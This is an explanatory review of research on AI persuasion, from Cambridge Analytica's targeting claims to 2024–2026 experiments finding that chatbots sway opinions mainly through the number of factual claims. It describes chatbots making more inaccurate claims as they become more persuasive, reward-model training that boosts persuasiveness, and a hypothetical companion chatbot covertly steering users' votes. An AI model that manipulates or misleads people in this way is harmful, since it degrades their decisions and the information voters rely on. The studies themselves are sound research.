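# How expert opinion on AI persuasion moved from fears of manipulation to findings about information

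## Fears of psychological targeting and superhuman persuasion, 2016 to 2023

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change people's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. It includes software that chooses which advertisement a voter sees, and chatbots such as ChatGPT that argue with a person directly. Public worry about it grew sharply after 2016, when executives of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica said they could infer voters' personalities from data and shape messages to match. Many commentators then expected AI to persuade people in the same way, but more effectively. Experiments in 2024 and 2025 instead found that chatbots shifted political opinions mainly by supplying many factual claims, true or false, and that tailoring messages to the individual added little.

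Experts always disagreed about the earlier view. Psychologists had experiments that seemed to support it, while political scientists who tested real campaigns suspected that little moved voters.

### Persuasion, manipulation and targeting

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind and several universities, uses "persuasion" as an umbrella term for influence that a person can, at least in theory, resist. The term excludes coercion, which works by threats, and exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. It covers rational persuasion, which gives people "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence", and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's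 decision-making.

On this definition, citing a false statistic in a calm, factual tone is manipulation, even if the speaker knows nothing about the listener's personality. An appeal to emotion is not necessarily manipulation, since good reasoning takes relevant feelings into account. Rational persuasion can also do harm. For example, someone might follow sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

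El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". They give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, raises the harder case of someone who selects facts that may all be true but still give a misleading overall picture. Jones and Bergen also treat covertness as part of manipulation, while El-Sayed and colleagues leave it out of their formal definition. Two researchers could therefore classify the same conversation differently.

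Microtargeting means sending different messages to different people based on data about them. Psychological targeting is microtargeting that matches messages to inferred personality traits. In research on chatbots, personalization means giving an AI model data about a user so that it can tailor its arguments to that user. None of these is manipulative by definition, since a campaign that sends farmers accurate facts about farm subsidies is also microtargeting. The dispute is mostly about matching messages to personality. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* (2023) lays the groundwork for a tool to warn users of messages matched to their personality, and calls such matching without a user's awareness "arguably a manipulative tactic".

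### What Cambridge Analytica claimed and what it had

Cambridge Analytica was an offshoot of SCL, a British firm that had worked on elections and military influence campaigns abroad. It worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump in the 2016 US presidential race. In September 2016 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told a New York conference that the firm could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. *Cambridge Analytica exposed* (2016), the investigation that brought the story to a wide public, describes his pitch. The firm scored people on the "Big Five" traits that psychologists commonly use (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and varied its message accordingly. For gun rights, Nix showed a burglar's hand smashing a window, meant for neurotic and conscientious voters, and a man and child shooting ducks at sunset, meant for agreeable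 voters who valued tradition.

The fear peaked in 2018, when Chris Wylie, who had helped launch Cambridge Analytica, said that the company had harvested millions of people's Facebook profiles and built models to "target their inner demons". A British parliamentary committee agreed that this was a new level of threat. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2024) quotes the committee's conclusion that relentless targeting that plays on people's fears and prejudices is "more invasive than obviously false information".

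Some of Cambridge Analytica's clients thought they had bought very little. Mother Jones reported in 2018 that the Cruz campaign had paid the firm millions of dollars, partly for an all-in-one campaign program named Ripon, before a Cambridge Analytica consultant admitted that it "doesn't exist". Staff on Ben Carson's campaign thought the firm was either out of its depth or a sham. Nix had also shown a voter on screen as an example of a persuadable Iowan, but the voter lived in North Carolina.

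The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, conducted the fullest investigation of the company, seizing its computers and examining some 700 terabytes of material. In a final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) traced the Facebook data to a personality quiz app by Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data on their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. Kogan's company used the quiz answers and Facebook "likes" to model personality, and gave SCL data about roughly 30 million registered US voters. SCL matched these records by name, date of birth and location to voter files and consumer data it had bought.

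SCL's marketing promised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million adults, which the ICO thought might be exaggerated. Evidence suggested that in September 2015 the firm's data included about 3,000 data points per person from one supplier, covering 100 million people, and about 500 per person from consumer-data companies, covering 160 million. It also included 570 Facebook likes per person for 30 million people. The psychological inventories, which were supposed to set the firm apart, had ten data points per person for 30 million people.

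The ICO found no proprietary technology in SCL's methods. The firm's analysts downloaded free, widely used software libraries, tried various kinds of predictive model and kept whichever scored best. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but the ICO judged that they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. It also found internal messages in which staff doubted the predictions and worried about what the company was telling the public. The ICO found no role for the firm in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond early enquiries involving membership data from the UK Independence Party, although the 2016 investigation had called the firm integral to Brexit.

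The ICO's investigators could not determine whether Kogan's data had been used in any particular part of a campaign, and several senior figures had refused interviews. A former member of the parliamentary committee complained in Byline Times (2020) that the letter was narrow and omitted newer matters, such as a Channel 4 News report on the Trump campaign's attempts to deter African American voters. More basically, the ICO was enforcing data protection law and did not measure whether any advertisement had changed a vote. Its findings are strong evidence against the company's boasts but weak evidence on whether psychological targeting would work if done more competently.

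### The Facebook advertising experiments

People who took the threat seriously could cite *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) as evidence. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers targeted them by their likes instead. Using a database of millions of people who had taken a 100-item personality questionnaire and shared their Facebook likes, they computed the average personality of the people behind each like and picked the likes with the most extreme averages. Liking "Stargate", for example, was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion. They then wrote advertisements for people at each end of a trait and showed both versions to both audiences.

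Across three campaigns the ads reached about 3.7 million people.

| Product and trait | People reached | Purchases or installs | Odds ratio for purchases or installs | Odds ratio for clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, extraversion | 3,129,993 | 390 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| Crossword app, openness | 84,176 | 500 | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| Puzzle game, introverted audience | 534,250 | 1,837 | 1.15 | 1.30 |

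An odds ratio of 1.54 means that the odds of a purchase were 54% higher when the ad matched the viewer's personality. The absolute numbers are small. Matched beauty ads produced 238 purchases and mismatched ones 152, or about 15 and 10 per 100,000 people reached. Clicks on those ads did not differ. In the crossword campaign, the whole advantage came from people low in openness; those high in openness installed the app about equally often whichever ad they saw. The puzzle-game test was less controlled because it compared the company's standard ad with one tailored version, both shown to a single audience. A better-written ad could produce the same result, although Matz and colleagues report further analysis suggesting that this was not the whole explanation.

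Kosinski told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that the research confirmed that psychological targeting is "not only possible but effective as a tool of digital mass ...".

The main technical objection is that an algorithm, rather than chance, decides who sees which ad. Advertising platforms look for the users most likely to respond to each ad, so two ads aimed at the same audience can reach different kinds of people. *The A-B Test Deception*, a seminar paper on experiments run with platforms' own tools, argues that this undermines comparisons between ads. In the crossword campaign, the matching ad reached 18,210 people in the low-openness audience, while the mismatched ad reached 8,926. That difference is some reason for concern, though it does not prove that the groups differed in kind, and the result held after controlling for age and gender. But the researchers could not control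 for everything Facebook's algorithm might have used, so some of the gap in installs may be due to the algorithm finding keener crossword players for one of the ads.

Matz and colleagues thought their estimates were conservative because they had inferred each person's personality from a single like. They had chosen to study consumer products because these were ethically uncontroversial. The estimates may be conservative for shopping, but they may not be for political persuasion, since installing a crossword app doesn't require anyone to change a political opinion.

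### Doubts from research on campaigns

Political scientists had meanwhile been testing campaign contact on actual voters. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments with nine new ones of their own, mostly on door-to-door canvassing. Their best estimate was that contact has zero effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections. When they pooled the earlier studies, contact in the last two months before an election had an effect of 0.13 percentage points, or one voter persuaded in about 800. Their most optimistic estimate was one in 175.

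One exception was contact many months before an election, which did seem to persuade people when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect had faded in the studies that checked again later. Campaigns also had real effects in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters cannot rely on a party label. A few campaigns succeeded when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing side spent heavily to identify voters who would object and inform them of those positions. Kalla and Broockman argue that by election day most voters have already heard whatever they care to remember, and otherwise vote by party loyalty. In their explanation, a message's effect depends on how much new information it gives voters, and personality plays no role.

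Their evidence was thinner for television and online advertising. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) supplied some of the missing evidence. Over 29 weeks of the 2016 campaign, the researchers randomly assigned about 34,000 Americans to watch real presidential ads or a car insurance commercial, testing 49 ads in 59 experiments. On average, an ad moved a candidate's favorability by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

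The effects also varied little, which matters more for targeting than their small average. If messages work only on the right people, a small average could hide large effects that cancel out. Coppock and colleagues compared effects by party, state, timing, sponsor and tone, and found little variation except that Democrats tended to respond more to pro-Democratic ads. They concluded that expensive efforts to tailor ads "require careful consideration". A field test by Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), with more than a million impressions of digital ads, also found a very small effect on vote share.

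Coppock, Hill and Vavreck did not measure personality, however, so a defender of psychological targeting could reply that they had not tested it. They also tested only the effect of one more ad in a year full of them, not the effect of a whole campaign. The concern about averages remains. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) argues that research on digital platforms still relies on average effects and often misses the effects on groups that campaigns single out.

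The two literatures conflict less than they appear to, because Matz and colleagues compared a matched ad with a mismatched one, while the political scientists compared an ad with no ad. If an ordinary ad shifts vote intention by 0.7 points, an ad that is 50 percent more effective shifts it by about one point. Psychological targeting could therefore have a real effect that is still far smaller than Nix promised.

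### Language models revive the fear

All of this research concerned messages that people had written in advance. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write a new message for each person and answer objections as they come up. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) explain why this might matter. They define AI persuasion as any change an AI system causes in its users' beliefs, intended or not.

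Burtell and Woodside expected AI to shift persuasive power toward those with the expertise, money and personal data to use it, and toward those beyond the reach of regulation. An AI system could hold millions of individual conversations at once without the volunteers that door-knocking requires, and opinion might change before political institutions could react. They also stressed that people's relationships with AI systems could be used to persuade them. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot first developed by Microsoft, had drawn 660 million users by 2020, and its sessions averaged 23 conversational turns, compared with nine in text messaging between people. They imagined a virtual romantic partner asking what the user had thought of a political debate and then steering the conversation toward doubts about one candidate. They warned that, at the extreme, such systems could contribute to humanity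 losing control of its own future. They considered bans, labels for AI agents, truthfulness requirements and legal remedies, but thought none of these would fully solve the problem.

The paper is an argument about what could happen, and it offers little evidence for the power of personalization. It cites customer surveys in which 76% of people said they were frustrated when recommendations were not personalized and 78% said personalization made them more likely to buy again. These answers about shopping do little to show that personalization can change someone's mind about a candidate.

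The best-known version of the idea is a social media post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On 25 October 2023 he wrote that AI would probably be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". A copy of the post on the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* page shows 3.7 million views.

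The post predicts that superhuman persuasion will come before general intelligence. It gives no date and does not define "superhuman", which could mean better than an average person, better than the best professional campaigner, or able to convince almost anyone of almost anything. It also does not explain how the persuasion would work. A machine could fulfil the prediction by detecting and exploiting each person's weak points, or by knowing more relevant facts than any human opponent and producing them instantly.

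Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, a Fox News report, noted that Altman had not explained the strange outcomes and asked people in technology and politics what they made of his claim. Christopher Alexander, an analytics executive, dismissed the idea of a "subliminal coded message" and expected AI to get better at learning which content works, how often and when, as digital advertising already did. Aiden Buzzetti, who heads a political group, saw "nothing to it right now" because chatbots so often invented facts. Phil Siegel, the founder of a disaster-preparedness organization, thought some AI had already reached the level Altman described, and compared the danger to that of believing a human expert who turns out to be wrong.

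## Experiments that pointed to facts rather than tailoring, 2024 and 2025

Early tests gave conflicting results on whether language models persuade better when they know something about their audience. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages from ChatGPT were more persuasive when they matched the reader's psychological profile. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), people debated either another person or GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. When GPT-4 had basic demographic facts about its opponent, its odds of increasing the opponent's agreement were 81% higher than a human debater's. Without those facts, it had no statistically clear advantage.

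*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that GPT-4's political messages persuaded people, but that microtargeted messages were no more persuasive overall than generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result on controversial American issues. Neither customizing a message nor letting people interact with the model was clearly more persuasive than a single generic message.

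In a well-known study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A chatbot then answered that evidence point by point. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The chatbot tailored its replies to each person's stated reasons, not to their personality, and the replies consisted largely of facts, so the result didn't show whether the tailoring or the facts had reduced belief.

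### The British experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), tested these explanations against each other on a much larger scale. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the team recruited 42,357 British adults through an online survey platform. Some people took part more than once, so there were 76,977 responses in total.

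Each participant rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated the position again. The positions covered 707 issues, balanced between left and right. Participants had to stay for only two turns to be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion, in percentage points, between the participants who talked with these models and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

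Conversation was more persuasive than a static message, contrary to what Argyle and colleagues had found. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the arguments:

- They gave the model the participant's initial rating and written explanation.
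- They trained models on past conversations, about half of which came with details of the participant, such as age, gender, education, ideology and party.
- They gave the same kinds of detail to a second model that chose between possible replies.

Averaged over all three, personalization added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. The gain was statistically clear, but no method added more than one point in any of the studies. Earlier experiments were too small to measure an effect of that size precisely, which may be one reason they disagreed.

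The researchers also randomly assigned one of eight strategies to each conversation. The basic instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinion by 8.34 points. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.60 points, 27% more and the most of any strategy. Two techniques that have worked well for human campaigners did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views at length before offering any argument.

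In this comparison, only language models used those techniques, so the results don't show that storytelling or deep canvassing works badly between humans. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may see a machine as less empathetic, which would put it at a particular disadvantage with these two methods.

### Training a model to persuade

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after its initial training on text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but post-trained differently by OpenAI, differed by 3.5 points.

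Hackenburg and colleagues then did their own post-training, using two methods. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study. This added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The other method used a reward model, which scores another model's output. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 on two open models from Meta. The smaller one became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger system. The gain was only about 0.6 points on models that their developers had already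 post-trained extensively.

### Counting the claims

To explain why some conditions persuaded more than others, the researchers had GPT-4o extract every checkable claim from every message, such as a statistic or a description of a policy. It found 466,769. A conversation's information density is the number of these claims it contains, whether or not they are true. Two professional fact-checkers counted claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

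The strategies that produced more claims were also more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all combinations of model, training, strategy and personalization, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training.

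They also estimated the effect of using every effective method at once, by selecting the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Change among people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
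| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

The most persuasive conversations had about 17 more claims than average. At 0.30 points per claim, those extra claims could account for about 5 of the 6.5 points by which these conversations beat the average, if the link between claims and persuasion is causal.

It is less certain that information density causes persuasion. The researchers randomized the strategies, so the differences in persuasion between them are real effects, but they did not randomize the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also sound more confident or organize its case better, and either could be what persuades people. Across only eight strategies, the correlation between information density and persuasiveness was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99, which is compatible with anything from a very weak link to a nearly perfect one.

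The reward model's effect is harder to explain this way. It made Meta's models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about a third of a point. The reward model must also have been selecting for something the claim count doesn't capture, perhaps better-chosen claims or better wording.

### Accuracy fell as persuasion rose

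The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% of all claims met that threshold. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers.

The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. That version was also more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. The averages in the table imply that the most persuasive conversations each contained nearly seven inaccurate claims, up from about one. Accurate claims also rose, from fewer than five to nearly sixteen.

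Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the false claims were what persuaded people. When they told one of Meta's models to use fabricated information, its effect on opinion was 0.7 points lower than with the ordinary information strategy, a difference that could be due to chance. This was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison across all the conditions gives better evidence. After the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. The most likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce many claims runs short of good ones and starts to make mistakes, while its listeners respond to the number of claims.

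### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Nature* on the same day as the British study and shared some of its researchers. It tested whether chatbots could change people's opinions of candidates. In the United States, Canada and Poland, participants talked with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. They knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The chatbot had information on which candidate they preferred, how likely they were to vote and which topic they cared about most. It was instructed to be polite and to rely on facts.

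In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues also tested chatbots with one persuasive technique removed at a time. They instructed some chatbots not to use facts. In Poland, they instructed others not to adapt to the person and to give arguments that would suit any voter. The table shows the final gap between the two chatbots' audiences on a 100-point scale of candidate preference.

| Election | Participants | Gap with normal instructions | Change without facts | Change without personalization |
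|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | −5.9 | not tested |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | −7.7 | −1.6 (not significant) |

Taking away the chatbots' facts reduced their persuasive effect by more than half in Canada and by about three-quarters in Poland. These chatbots still had all the personal details, so tailoring alone could not make up for the missing facts.

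In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the instruction that forbade facts also banned rationality, counterevidence and critical thinking. One chatbot following it compared Mark Carney, the Liberal candidate in Canada, to a ship's captain and then to a skilled gardener. A referee called the instruction "extremely lobotomizing" in the study's peer-review file. The experiment is good evidence that reasoned, factual argument matters, but it can't separate the effect of the facts from that of the reasoning.

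People can cite this study for either side of the question of whether personalization matters. Lin and colleagues had two language models score the conversations for 27 persuasion strategies. In the American data, chatbots that responded more to a person's own concerns were more persuasive, and an early draft presented this as a main finding. This was only a correlation, so a referee asked for experiments that would show cause, and the researchers added the ones in Canada and Poland. In those experiments, personalization did not correlate strongly with persuasion, and removing it in Poland made no significant difference. The researchers concluded in their reply to the referees that personalization is not necessary for a large effect, but left open whether it had mattered in the United States.

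The Polish test could not rule out a moderate benefit. Its 95% interval ran from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 3, so personalization might have accounted for more than half of the effect or none of it. The British estimate is far more precise and is stronger evidence that the benefit is small.

The American effect was also much smaller than the other two. Lin and colleagues suggest that voters had already heard a lot about Donald Trump, so more facts had less effect. This fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation of why campaigns rarely persuade anyone late in a general election. An experiment in Massachusetts on a less familiar question, a ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, also supports this explanation. Among people without extreme views on the measure, those who talked with a chatbot in favor of it ended up 23 points more supportive than those who talked with one against it.

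In all three countries, chatbots supporting the right-leaning candidate made less accurate claims. The gap was largest in the United States, at 22.5 points on a 100-point accuracy scale, and 12 other models showed the same pattern. The pro-Trump chatbot was no more persuasive than the one supporting Kamala Harris, so inaccuracy did not seem to help, as in the British study.

### How experts restated the risk

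Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the persuasive power of AI in the near future would come less from personalization or larger models than from training and instructions that get models to use more information. They worried about companies with exclusive access to the best post-training, and about extremists or foreign governments, who could avoid the safeguards on commercial models by adding a reward model to a small open one. They also thought chatbots might come to outdo even elite human persuaders, because a chatbot can produce relevant claims almost instantly.

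David Rand, a senior author of both papers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, 2025). But Rand also warned that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", according to the online magazine The Good Men Project. A chatbot that gives twenty true facts in favor of a policy and none against it would pass every fact-check in these studies.

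The study described in LSE's news release *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) compared models and strategies, not individual arguments, and found no sign that a false claim persuades better than a true one. The release was less precise, saying that the most persuasive arguments made by AI tend to be the least accurate.

*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025), a commentary published in *Science* alongside the British study, described the danger as "an extensive threat of misinformation". Argyle, who had led the earlier experiments on customized messages, started from the ideal that voters weigh the evidence for different views and follow the better argument, which they can do only if they can get reliable information about many positions. On this view, the danger is damage to the information available to voters, which a persuader can cause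 without knowing anyone's weaknesses.

In a *Nature* commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025), who had both refereed Lin and colleagues' paper, asked who would control this ability to persuade. They wanted regulators to examine how companies train and optimize their models, as well as what the models say. They also proposed that developers disclose the aims of their post-training, that people be told when they are talking with an AI, and that the law limit the use of AI in political outreach.

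Others found the results encouraging. Vargiu and Nai took some hope from seeing that polite, evidence-based argument could still change minds. Another referee had asked whether, because the chatbots were civil and fairly accurate, readers might find them "mildly reassuring" compared with cable news and social media. The title of Stafford's (2025) response begins *Language models are persuasive* and goes on to call this "a good thing".

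## Whether the finding holds for expert rivals, real actions and everyday use

The 2025 experiments mostly measured what paid volunteers said they believed minutes after talking with a chatbot. They left open whether a skilled human could be as persuasive, whether people act on their new opinions, and whether chatbots change the minds of people who aren't paid to listen. Researchers tested all three in 2026.

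### A contest with skilled persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes with a randomly assigned partner, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The researchers told the AI models to focus on information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 British experiments.

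They also looked for strong human opponents. They ran a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. The 56 debaters they recruited had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and each had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

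| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, they practiced against it, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and looked up what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made about 1.6 more factual claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The AI's leads in the table pool three experiments, except for its lead over the coached debaters,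 which comes only from the debaters' own experiment. In that experiment, the debaters had trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching.

The 2025 British experiments had tried deep canvassing and moral reframing only with chatbots. In this study, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison.

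All the conversations were in text, between strangers. Canvassers might do better face to face, and people might be more open to someone they know and trust.

### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI replied in under a second with 294 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore limited some of the AI models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. These models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

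Groups of human and AI persuaders that made more claims also tended to change opinions more. Across 13 conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average opinion change (R² = 0.89). Averages leave out the differences between individuals, so this doesn't mean that claims explain 89% of why one person changed their mind and another didn't. The researchers measured the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40.

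The speed limit changed several things at once, so its effect can't be attributed to facts alone. A short message contains fewer claims, but it also has less room for explanation. A wait of a minute and a half gives the reader time to think of objections, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left less opportunity for this. Participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but they also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less. To isolate the effect of facts, an experiment would have to vary the number of claims while keeping length and timing the same.

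Something besides the number of claims seems to matter too. The coaching figures imply that the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. They may have chosen their claims better, or gained something from being human that the count doesn't measure.

*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, separates some of these influences. Telling the chatbot to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive roughly halved their length but did not detectably weaken their effect. This suggests that length matters little by itself, at least down to half the usual amount. The effect also did not detectably weaken when the researchers removed the instruction to persuade and left the chatbot to supply relevant facts and counterarguments. It was clearly weaker only when they told the chatbot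 to avoid evidence and reasoned counterargument. But that instruction removed reasoning along with facts, as also happened in the Canadian and Polish election experiments.

It is also unclear why making more claims would persuade people more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, or that a longer list is more likely to contain the argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If so, the AI would persuade partly through a mental shortcut, which comes close to manipulation as El-Sayed and colleagues define it.

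Participants were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so a persuader who runs out of true claims would lose little persuasiveness by adding false ones.

Most of the effect faded within months. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. About 14% of the AI's original effect remained, compared with 36% to 42% after one month in the 2025 British study. A single conversation in January would therefore have little effect on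 a November election, although one in the week before the vote might have more. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

### Petitions and donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked with an AI model for about seven minutes on average. The model tried to get participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group discussed a neutral topic. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organization behind the petition.

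The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment could also switch a donation from the organization to another charity, and those who had talked with the persuasive AI were 11.3 points more likely to keep it with the organization.

The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. These figures are imprecise because they rest on so few conditions. For the eight strategies, the standard formula gives a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong link is possible.

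The direct comparison of instructions is better evidence. In the first experiment, telling the model to give information about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But the two kinds of instruction raised signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 points.

In the second experiment, issue information was again among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it was the weakest for getting people to sign, with an effect of 16.2 points. A prompt that combined all the strategies had the largest effect on signing, at 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan when and how they would act (21.2) and moving them from small commitments to larger ones (20.6). The remaining strategies fell between these and issue information. They included emotional appeals, prompting people to imagine regretting inaction, and facts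 about what signing would achieve. Issue information still produced about two-thirds of the effect of the combined prompt.

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing persuasion from mobilization. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Someone who already opposes nuclear weapons may need a push to act, but doesn't need more facts about them.

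The result of the contest with professional canvassers seems to conflict with this. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI, instructed to rely on facts, raised it by 21.3 pence.

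These facts were about what a donation achieves, not about child poverty or the charity's cause in general, and may be better suited to getting people to act. But the researchers gave the AI only one strategy, so they could not show that facts were responsible for its success. Participants' ratings suggest a mixture of causes, since the AI's largest advantages over the canvassers were in getting people to plan their giving and in building on small commitments.

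About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and found no detectable effect on how much they donated. A fading effect matters less for actions than for opinions, though, because people rarely take back a signature or donation when their enthusiasm wears off.

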